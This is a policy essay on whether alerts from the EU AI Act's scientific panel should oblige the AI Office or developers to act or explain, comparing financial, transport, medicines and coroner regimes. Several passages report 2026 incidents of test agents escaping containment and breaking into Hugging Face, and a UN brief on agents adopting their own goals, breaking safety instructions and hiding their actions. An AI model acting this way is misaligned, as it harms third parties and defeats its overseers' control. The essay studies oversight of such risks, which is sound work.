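On 12 March, the AI Office asks for the test logs. The panel supplies them on 24 March, so the deadline moves to 7 April. On that day, the AI Office can send the developer a request for information or close the alert without telling the panel why.

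If the EU had a risk board for AI with the same rules as the ESRB, the board could issue a warning about the model on 1 March, but Article 17 would not require a reply. To get one, the board would have to agree on a recommendation. It might recommend that the AI Office test the model with its safeguards removed and, if the model broke into a network, ask the developer for stronger safeguards.

The board would also choose the deadline. The shortest one in the stablecoin recommendation was about 14 weeks after the ESRB adopted it, and the same interval in this case would end on 7 June. By then, the AI Office would have to report on the test or justify not carrying it out. It might answer that the developer had already fixed the weakness, or that the panel's logs came from an older version of the model. The experts could check either claim and, if it was wrong, go back with better evidence.

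If the answer was poor, the board would have to judge it. At the pace of the cyber assessment, it would do so in May 2028, and by then the developer might well have replaced the model. The ESRB's timetable suits risks that build up over years, such as excessive lending, but it would be far too slow for a model that 5,000 firms already use. But the delay comes from the deadlines and the grading, and the duty to give reasons does not depend on either.

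### Insiders and outsiders

The governors of the national central banks, the heads of the three European supervisory agencies and a representative of the Commission all vote on the ESRB's General Board. They therefore help to write recommendations for their own institutions or for close colleagues. They know what a supervisor can realistically do. The board meets at least four times a year, and a governor who ignores a recommendation has to face the others at the next meeting. But members may also be reluctant to criticise one another, or to recommend something they would not want to do themselves.

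The panel's members have no such stake in the AI Office's record. They also cannot work for a developer, or have a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. But they depend on the institution they are supposed to alert. Under the panel regulation, the European Commission appoints the experts for renewable two-year terms and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office helps run the secretariat and can dismiss an expert who breaks the independence rules. An expert who wanted a second term might hesitate to complain that the office had closed an alert too easily. Peer pressure is also unlikely to work well between a regulator and a group of part-time scientists.

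The ESRB also has 15 outside experts on its Advisory Scientific Committee, but the committee gives advice only when the ESRB's chair or General Board asks, and its three leaders hold only three of the 37 votes. These experts cannot issue a warning without the support of central bankers and other officials. The AI panel can send an alert without any official's support, but it lacks the standing that central bank governors bring to a recommendation.

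The ESRB also has stronger rights to information than the panel. Article 15 of the ESRB regulation requires supervisors and central banks to give the ESRB the information it needs. If the ESRB wants data about individual firms, it must justify the request, and the relevant European agency can ask for further justification. Once the ESRB has provided that, the authorities must hand over whatever they can legally access. The AI Office, by contrast, can refuse the panel's requests for information altogether. An alert may therefore rest on weaker evidence than a recommendation, which is a good reason to let the AI Office decide against action but doesn't explain why it should be able to do so without giving reasons.

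### A weak duty next to strong powers

In finance, addressees vary widely in their power to act on a danger. A bank supervisor can often impose requirements directly, but several of the stablecoin recommendations asked the Commission to propose changes to the law, which the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt. The AI Office has much more direct control over the danger described in an alert, since it can test the model itself and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

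If every alert obliged the AI Office to use these powers, a developer could face an intrusive investigation just because 31 experts were suspicious. Under an act-or-explain duty, the office could still decline to investigate if it gave adequate reasons.

The same powers also make a mistaken closure more serious. The ESRB can send a recommendation to authorities in every member state, so if one refuses, the others can still act. The panel, however, addresses its alerts only to the AI Office. If the office wrongly closes the hypothetical alert, no other recipient can compel the developer to let it test the model, and the panel's main option is to send the office another alert.

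### Can there be a duty to explain without a recommendation?

A critic could object that "act or explain" makes sense only if someone has proposed an action. If the panel reports only that a model seems able to break into networks, the AI Office has no proposal to reject.

The EBA's duty shows that this objection is overstated. The agency has to explain why it has not acted on a warning, even if the warning contains no proposal. It can explain why the risk is smaller than the ESRB believes, why existing measures are enough, or why the problem lies outside its powers. The AI Office could give similar explanations. It would also be easy to tell when it had to give one, because it already has to close any alert on which it launches no formal measure.

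The objection is much stronger when the addressee has done something, but not enough. Suppose the AI Office sends the developer two brief questions about the invented alert and then does nothing more. It has launched a measure, so a duty to explain inaction would not apply. The panel also could not easily show that the response was inadequate, since it never said what an adequate response would be. The ESRB's assessors can judge partial action by comparing it with a recommendation, which often comes with detailed criteria. The EBA rule does not solve this problem, and it also lacks any test of whether the agency's explanation is adequate. On the five-level scale, the rule falls between a duty to reply and a full act-or-explain duty.

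The panel could solve part of the problem by adding a proposal to an alert, such as testing the model without its safeguards within two months. Article 90(3) does not prevent this. But 31 experts who share a suspicion may disagree about the remedy, and settling that first could delay the alert. The ESRB can avoid this delay by issuing a warning at once and a recommendation later. The panel can also make recommendations as part of its other tasks, but the panel regulation sets no deadline for the AI Office to consider them and does not require the Office to answer.

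## What has the scientific panel done so far?

The scientific panel has advised the AI Office on its first cases, but there is no public sign that it has sent a qualified alert. The Commission originally expected alerts to come first, in the year before its enforcement powers began. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission also hoped the prospect of alerts would encourage AI companies to adopt the EU's voluntary code of practice before it could fine anyone.

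For most of that year, there was no panel to send an alert. The Commission's call for experts ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*, so the Commission was still recruiting when the alerts were supposed to begin. It appointed the first experts eight and a half months after the call closed.

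The dispute over access to Claude Mythos Preview took place during that gap. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model's cyber capabilities within six days. A panel could have based an alert on those tests, but the AI Office could not yet have compelled Anthropic to cooperate. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, promised only that the Commission would get access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August.

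The European Commission says that when it appointed the experts in June 2026, it chose no more than three from any one country and looked for knowledge of subjects including offensive cyber risk and the measurement of computing power. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office began enforcement without any visible help from the panel. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers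 from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were in the August round.

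Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, and that a new lead scientific adviser supports its testing of models. So the office no longer depends on the panel for outside warnings. Some of its other sources, such as a developer's employees, may know far more about a model than the panel does.

### From the October meeting to the November questions

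The panel's first known involvement in a specific case was a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The agenda also covered how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

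In her opening remarks, Virkkunen described questions the Commission had already asked developers, including whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The panel's own assessment is not public.

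The European Commission says that since that meeting, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The AI Office asked them about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and safety practices as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

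Two of these questions match what the panel discussed in October. Asking about every breach is an obvious way to follow up on the experts' worry about unreported incidents, and monitoring was on the agenda. The panel probably had some influence, but it is hard to say how much, because the Commission itself had chosen to discuss these incidents with the panel and might have asked much the same questions without it.

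The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, in Brussels and online, and its members met in person for the first time. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific help, and invited members to propose topics. The panel was nearly six months into its two-year term and still planning much of its work. Members spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

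### Has the panel sent an alert?

A search on 6 December 2026 found no qualified alert from the panel and no announcement of one. The panel could still have sent one in confidence, because the rules do not clearly require anyone to publish an alert and the AI Office can close one without announcing it.

If the panel has sent no alerts, there are several plausible reasons. The panel is new, its members are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, and 31 of them have to agree to an alert. They may also have seen little point in a formal alert while the AI Office was already asking for their advice. The public record does not show which reason mattered most.

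The best-known incidents of 2026 were also a poor test of the alert procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials themselves, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) also reported, so the Commission did not need the panel to tell it about them, and it was then willing to investigate. An alert would matter most if the experts were worried about a model and the AI Office was not, but no such disagreement has become public. The panel's advice may have worked well in the autumn because both sides wanted to know the same things, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if they did not.

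### What could an alert have added to the Hugging Face case?

An alert from the panel could hardly have stopped the agents that OpenAI was testing from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel was only weeks old, and OpenAI held the evidence about the tests. The panel could have asked the Commission to request that evidence, but the Commission had no power to enforce such a request until 2 August.

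An alert after the breach could at least have set a deadline. If the panel had sent a complete one on 3 August, the AI Office would have had to decide by 17 August whether to launch a formal measure. That is a week before the first general requests and more than seven weeks before the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public. But the most likely measure would have been a request for information, which the AI Office eventually sent anyway, so the alert might have saved a few weeks.

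An alert could have been more useful for models that had not yet caused a known incident. If the breach came from training methods that several developers use, other models might behave the same way, and their developers might have reported nothing. The panel could have sent an alert about one of those models if it had evidence about that particular model. The RubyGems case was perhaps a better opportunity, because the AI Office had no formal report from OpenAI. The panel could have assessed the outside researchers' evidence and given the office a reasoned opinion on it.

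### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, so the Commission may have no power to act on the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute to public attention in October.

Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. The breaches happened before the developers had placed the models on the EU market. He thinks it is a stretch to say that when an agent escapes from a test, the company has put it into service.

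An anonymous Commission official accepted part of this, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which had customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

Farrell went further in a commentary about Mythos that The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised, and argued that the Act addresses systemic cyber risks throughout a model's life, including the first stage of training. On this third reading, the AI Office has a legal basis for some oversight before release, as long as the developer plans to offer the model in the EU.

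The choice between these readings affects alerts as well as fines. If Scannell is right, the AI Office would have nothing to enforce after an alert about a model in testing, even if the model had escaped. On the Commission's reading, the office could act only once the model had escaped and affected the EU market, too late for the alert to serve as an early warning. Only Farrell's reading would let the office act on a suspicion about a model that was still contained.

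Scannell's reading seems closest to the exemption as Euronews describes it, because an activity does not obviously stop being a test when it goes wrong. Under that reading, however, a developer would answer to the AI Office for the models it sells but not for an unreleased model that breaks into a European company. Lawmakers probably did not want that result, although Scannell says they never foresaw the problem.

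The Commission may soon have to defend its position in a formal case. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission has only requested information, and a spokesperson said that it was still assessing the replies.

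### A public warning that nobody had to answer

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, released a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The brief is titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

The UN panel concluded that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal (one the developer did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control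 of more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a reason for confidence.

The brief resembles an expert alert in many ways, although it concerns an incident rather than one named model. Unlike an alert, it had no addressee. The UN panel's reports are meant to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so neither OpenAI nor any government had a duty to reply, which counts as "no duty" on the five-level scale.

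The brief came out as world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. That week, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, spoke to the Security Council and called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio is also a member of the EU's scientific panel. The brief may therefore have influenced the October meeting, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

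The UN panel could say publicly what it thought had gone wrong, but it could not make OpenAI answer questions. The EU panel's questions reached OpenAI and Anthropic through the AI Office, and the Commission can fine a developer for misleading answers. The public has not seen the EU panel's reasoning or the companies' replies, so outsiders cannot judge whether the panel asked the right questions or got good answers.

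Some of those outsiders want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by early October the Commission already faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with every further step available, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

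The signatories also demand that the EU build the capacity to check what developers say, because the Act's strictest obligations rest on the developers' own declarations. The autumn's requests also relied on developers' own accounts. The panel helped the AI Office ask companies how often their models had breached containment, but the answers will omit any breach that a company has missed or left out. To find such a breach, the AI Office would need other evidence, such as its own evaluation of the models or a report from someone inside the company.

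## Should an alert bind the regulator?

The main argument for making an alert bind the AI Office is that nobody else can compel a developer to cooperate. In the hypothetical case, neither the panel nor the 5,000 firms that use the model could demand that it be tested without its safeguards. The developer could run that test and keep the result secret.

Inaction is also harder to see than action, because the AI Office can close an alert without announcing it. EU law gives citizens a right to request Commission documents, but a journalist would first have to suspect that an alert existed. The Commission could then withhold the documents to protect public security, an investigation or a company's commercial interests.

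An act-or-explain duty would leave the decision with the AI Office. The Office could still decline to act because the evidence was weak or another model was more urgent, as long as it told the panel why. Several public authorities have worked under similar duties for years, with mixed results.

### US transport agencies and crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Since 1975, federal law has required the Secretary of Transportation to answer its recommendations. Under section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary has 90 days to tell the Board in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must include a timetable for whatever the department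 will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board publishes each recommendation and reply in a free database. The Secretary also sends Congress an annual report on the airline recommendations that the department has refused or has not finished adopting.

The U.S. Code's *Responses to safety recommendations* imposes a similar 90-day duty on the Coast Guard. Companies have no such duty under section 1135. The NTSB's guidance page *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* simply asks all recipients to respond within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

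According to the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, the Board has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as "acceptable". This is weaker support for a duty to answer than it seems, because the figure includes companies and others that don't have one. The rate also hardly changed from 1988 to 2008, staying between 80.5% and 82.5%, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009).

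According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the Board closed 43 recommendations that year to the Coast Guard and the transport department's agencies, which must all reply to the Board. It found the action acceptable in 36 of those cases (84%), compared with 77 of 82 (94%) for all other recipients. The percentages are approximate because the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals for the same year.

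The authorities with a duty to reply therefore did worse than everyone else. They probably receive harder requests. A manufacturer can revise a maintenance manual, as De Havilland Canada did after a seaplane crash that killed ten people, whereas a new federal rule can take years. So the comparison does not show whether the duty produces compliance. At the end of 2025, the Board considered these authorities' responses to 197 open recommendations unacceptable. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accounted for 60 of them.

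### What the FAA's answers were worth

The FAA's replies to the NTSB after a recent disaster show how the duty works in practice. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB found systemic failures at the FAA and issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

The FAA's replies appeared on the NTSB's website on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day period and the day before a Senate hearing, according to The Air Current. In many of them, the FAA said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" the proposal. It was especially vague about ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, which the NTSB has asked it to require since 2008. In 2022, the NTSB told the FAA that an earlier reply on the subject was insufficient. The FAA took almost a year and a half to answer that it would not pursue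 further requirements. The 90-day limit in section 1135 applies only to the first reply.

In September the Board rated 11 of the 33 replies "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). The Board uses this label when an agency disagrees with a recommendation, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. In its defence, the FAA (2026) said that it had gone further than the Board asked in separating helicopters from aeroplanes, and that some of the other proposals would require new rules or technical standards.

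The replies did help the FAA's critics. At the May hearing, Senator Tammy Duckworth told the head of the FAA that the NTSB had so far signed off on only two of the agency's actions (AIN, 2026). But pressure from Congress has limits. In July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the safety gaps were no closer to being fixed. By mid-September the House and the Senate had each passed a bill but had not agreed on a common text. The head of the FAA told Reuters that the agency could proceed on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

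The NTSB's annual report also prints each refusal by these authorities beside the Board's response, as a 2024 law requires. This makes weak explanations easy to spot. The FAA used almost the same text to answer two recommendations, one on guidance for its inspectors and the other on national standards for commercial air tours. The Coast Guard claimed that its new policies met a 2012 recommendation on testing civilian staff after accidents, but the Board found that the policies did not require alcohol tests.

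Explanations can also show that the obstacle lies in the law. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000. For nearly a quarter of those addressed to the FAA, the Board had either closed the recommendation after rating the response unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after a later crash. The correspondence on unacceptable responses referred to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 cases. A former head of the FAA explained that his agency had to justify the cost of a new rule, while the NTSB could recommend whatever it saw fit. Lawmakers can change the cost test if they think it is too strict, but they need to know that it was the reason for the refusal.

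### US financial regulators and the Oversight Council

The Treasury Secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which consists mainly of the heads of US financial regulators. Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, the Council can recommend stricter standards for a risky financial activity. The responsible regulator must impose those standards, or similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it has decided not to. The law does not set a standard for this explanation, but the Council reports to Congress on whether the regulator followed the recommendation.

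The Council first used this power on money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and which many investors treat like bank accounts. In 2008 a run on these funds spread panic through the financial system. According to an account quoted by Crane Data, the Council unanimously recommended reform in its 2011 and 2012 annual reports. But section 120 does not require anyone to respond to an annual report. In August 2012 Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shelved the reform because three of the five commissioners did not support it.

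Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then urged the Council to use section 120. The Council published three reform options for public comment 47 days later, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *FSOC Turns Up the Heat on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012). FSOC's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012) was only a draft, because the law requires consultation first. A final version would have recommended that the SEC adopt at least one of the reforms, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012).

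The Council never issued the final version. The SEC proposed its own rules in June 2013 and adopted them in July 2014. The rules required funds that hold corporate debt and serve institutional investors to let their share price float, and allowed funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals in a crisis.

The SEC therefore acted before it had to explain anything. The threat of a formal recommendation may have helped, since the Council's earlier appeals had not led to a vote. But the SEC also had a new chair by then, and its economists had completed a study that sceptical commissioners had asked for. It is impossible to say which mattered most. The reform did not solve the problem. Investors fled the same kind of fund in March 2020, and in 2023 the SEC abolished the power to suspend withdrawals that it had introduced in 2014.

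### The Commission and the European Medicines Agency

The Commission already has to explain when it departs from expert advice on medicines. A company that wants to sell certain medicines throughout the EU, including most new cancer drugs, applies to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's scientific committee gives an opinion, but the Commission decides. Under Article 10 of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, if the Commission's draft decision differs from the opinion, it must attach a detailed explanation of the differences. The member states see the draft before the Commission adopts it.

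Similarly, when the agency's main committee departs from a recommendation by the drug-safety committee, it must explain its scientific reasons.

The Commission almost always follows the agency, so there are few explanations to study. In May 2024, it declined to adopt the agency's opinion against renewing the authorisation of Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and asked the agency to review the evidence again. The agency again advised against renewal, and in March 2025 the Commission followed its advice. The Commission had questioned the experts without overruling them, and both had to re-examine the evidence before patients lost access to the drug.

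The medicines rule has a big advantage over any rule for alerts. An application has to end in a decision, and the company will complain if the Commission does nothing. With an alert about an AI model, there may be nobody waiting for the outcome, and the developer would usually be happy to hear nothing more. A duty to explain is therefore more necessary for alerts than for medicines, but also harder to enforce.

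### Does EU law already require reasons?

EU law contains a general duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions, as part of the right to good administration. If either provision applied when an alert is closed, the panel would not need a new rule.

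The leading judgment on departing from scientific advice is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (Case T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned it for fear that bacteria would become resistant to related antibiotics used in human medicine. An EU scientific committee concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council withdrew the additive's authorisation throughout the EU as a precaution. Pfizer challenged the withdrawal, and the court upheld it.

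The court held that the EU institutions did not have to follow the committee, which had scientific authority but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. But an institution that rejects such a committee's opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. It can rely on a further opinion from the same experts or on other evidence of comparable weight. By that standard, the AI Office would have to answer the panel's test logs with something like its own test results or an analysis of what was wrong with the logs, not just a statement that it did not share the panel's concern.

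However, *Pfizer* probably does not apply to an alert that the AI Office simply closes. In *Pfizer*, the Council had adopted a regulation that stopped a company from selling its product, so there was a legal act that needed reasons and a company with the right to challenge it. Closing an alert changes nobody's legal position. The EU courts can annul only acts with binding legal effects, and the duty to give reasons in Article 296 applies to legal acts. Article 41 of the Charter is broader, but it protects people whose own affairs the administration is handling. A panel that warns about someone else's model does not fit that description well.

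A member state has wider rights to sue than a company or a citizen, but it would still need an act to challenge. It could sue for failure to act if the AI Office never evaluated the alert. But that case would normally fail too once the office had closed the alert, because the office would then have taken a position.

*Pfizer* would matter more if the Commission took a formal decision that contradicted the panel. Suppose that in the invented case the Commission made the developer's promise of stronger safeguards binding, which is a legal act. If the panel had warned that users could remove the new safeguards within an hour, the Commission would have to address that warning in its reasons. It would also have to address the panel's advice if it lifted a model's systemic-risk designation against that advice. The gap in the law is therefore limited to alerts on which the Commission takes no formal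 decision, which are the alerts outsiders are least likely to hear about.

### Proposals to force a decision on AI warnings

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, says she wants the US government to have an early-warning mechanism that "forces decisions before the picture is complete". She compares that summer's AI incidents with the signs before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima disaster, and argues that in each case people had evidence of the danger and institutions discounted it.

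Easterly proposes a weekly council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. It would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for deciding what to do next and could order more government tests or convene an emergency response. Easterly says her former agency's partnership with technology companies lacked both the regular schedule and the consequences.

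Her plan makes one person responsible, so nobody can assume somebody else is handling the warning. The AI Act does not name such a person. But the plan is weaker than an act-or-explain duty in one respect, because the official would not have to give the council reasons. The companies would also help write warnings about their own models, which the EU panel's independence rules are meant to prevent.

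The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement on 16 November. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* calls for independent evaluations, continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses. These measures would produce more and better warnings, and make it more important to settle what the Commission must do when it receives one.

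### Control over enforcement priorities

An enforcement body with limited staff has to choose its cases. If the AI Office had to answer every alert, the concerns of the panel's 31 experts could divert it from more serious breaches.

For decades, the European Commission has received more complaints from companies about cartels and dominant rivals than it can investigate. In *Automec v Commission* (Case T-24/90, 1992), the Court of First Instance accepted that the Commission may set priorities and reject a complaint that is not important enough to the Community as a whole. But the Commission must give its legal and factual reasons. Under the current rules, a complainant can comment on those reasons before the Commission formally rejects the complaint, and can then challenge the rejection in court.

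The AI Office could have the same freedom. "We are using our evaluators on a more urgent case" would be an acceptable reason if it were true. The panel might disagree, but it would know that the office had not dismissed its evidence.

If the AI Office wrote that the invented model posed no serious danger, the developer could quote that statement to customers, or use it as a defence if the Commission later changed its mind. The office can reduce this risk by limiting its reasons to the evidence it had at the time and reserving the right to reopen the case. When the Commission rejects a competition complaint as a low priority, it does not certify that the company has obeyed the law. Similarly, it could close an alert without certifying that the model is safe.

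### Limits on delegating power

EU law restricts how far an institution can hand its powers to an outside body. The Court of Justice set out the rule in 1958 in *Meroni v High Authority* (Case 9/56). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme to subsidise scrap metal. The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not wide discretion that would amount to making policy.

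The court has since applied the rule less strictly. In 2014 it upheld a law that let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. It did so because the law set detailed conditions and the courts could review the regulator's decisions.

A duty to obey the panel's alerts would raise a problem under this doctrine. Deciding whether to investigate a developer requires judgement about evidence, priorities and proportionality, and "reason to suspect" is a loose condition for taking that decision away from the Commission. The panel is also a group of individual experts without the structure of an EU agency. A duty to explain avoids the problem because the AI Office still decides whether to investigate. Even if the panel could publish an opinion that the explanation was inadequate, it would not be exercising the Commission's powers. The problem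 would return only if such an opinion automatically started an investigation.

US law has an example of the stronger approach. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, can recommend that another bank regulator take enforcement action against false claims about deposit insurance. Under the statute published by govinfo, the other regulator has 30 days to take the action or offer a plan that the FDIC accepts. If it does neither, the FDIC can act itself. This works because the FDIC is already a regulator with its own enforcement staff, so the EU could not copy it without turning the panel into an agency.

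### Staff time and empty answers

Writing to the panel should add only modest work for the AI Office, though its evaluation unit is small and would have less time to test models. The office already has to evaluate every alert, so it should know why it is closing one. Alerts should also be rare, because 31 experts must agree to each one. By comparison, the FAA had to answer 33 recommendations at once after a single accident.

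Answering alerts would take much more work if every answer had to meet the standard in *Pfizer*. Two weeks may be enough to read the panel's evidence and identify a flaw, but probably not to repeat a difficult experiment. If the law required reasons with as much scientific weight as the panel's within that time, the AI Office might launch a token measure, such as a short request for information, to avoid writing them. It makes more sense to require short reasons at first and fuller ones if the panel objects.

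The FAA's record supports a more serious worry, that an agency can meet a deadline and still say nothing useful. Lawyers may prefer vague wording because it gives critics less to attack. The AI Office could close every alert with a sentence saying that it had examined the evidence and found no grounds for action.

Still, an empty answer is better than none if the experts can reply to it. The Coast Guard had claimed in writing to have solved the problem, and without that claim the NTSB could not have shown that the Coast Guard had left out alcohol tests. The NTSB has a division that follows up on replies, and it analysed 132 of them in 2025. The scientific panel has nothing comparable, and a duty to answer would achieve little if nobody read the answers.

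### When the regulator lacks power over the model

The AI Office may be unable to act even if it agrees with the panel, for instance because the model is still in testing or the developer has already published its weights. In such cases, a duty on the regulator does not reduce the danger.

It can, however, reveal the gap. Under Dodd-Frank, if no regulator is responsible for a company whose activities threaten the financial system, the Financial Stability Oversight Council must recommend legislation to Congress. The AI Office could likewise be required to state that it lacks the power to act and to inform the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. EU lawmakers would then learn of the gap through a specific case, before the model had caused any damage.

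New legislation would take years, so the panel would need someone who could act sooner. That is the developer if the model is in testing, or mainly the organisations that run copies of it if the weights have been published.

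## Should an alert bind the developer?

A developer can act on a warning without first checking whether it has the legal power to. It has the test results, the training records and the logs of how customers use the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter or switch off a feature for every customer at once. The AI Office would have to ask questions and evaluate the model before requesting such a measure.

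Outsiders know much less about a model than its developer does, and at least one developer accepts this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. In the invented case, the panel only suspects that the model can break into computer networks once someone removes its safeguards. The developer probably still has a version without them and could test this within days.

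Experts can also write to a developer that no regulator has power over, but a legal duty to answer would apply only where the law creating it applies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the AI Act already covers companies outside the EU if they put a model on the EU market. However, the Act may not cover a model that is still in testing. If it doesn't, lawmakers would have to put the duty in a law that does.

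### Coroners' reports to companies

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths and the coroner thinks someone should act, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to a person or organisation that may have the power to act. The recipient can be a hospital, a ministry or a private company.

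The Chief Coroner's *Chapter 16*, part of a manual for coroners, gives the recipient of a coroner's report 56 days to reply unless the coroner allows more time. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. The coroner identifies the danger but must not prescribe the remedy. A panel that agreed on a suspicion about a model but not on a solution could work the same way.

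Many recipients don't reply. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project, found that 1,495 reports (28%) had received no response and 741 (14%) only a partial one, according to Patient Safety Learning. The law firm TLT, using the same project's data, reports that 25.2% of responses were overdue on 1 July 2025. The 28% and 25.2% figures may be too high if the tracker can count only published replies, because recipients can ask to keep theirs private.

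The Preventable Deaths Tracker's *Deaths in the NHS* (2024) compares ambulance services, which all have the same legal duty. Two of them had published responses to 67% of the reports they received, while London's had published responses to 35%. A difference in law cannot explain that gap, so how each service handles the reports probably matters a good deal.

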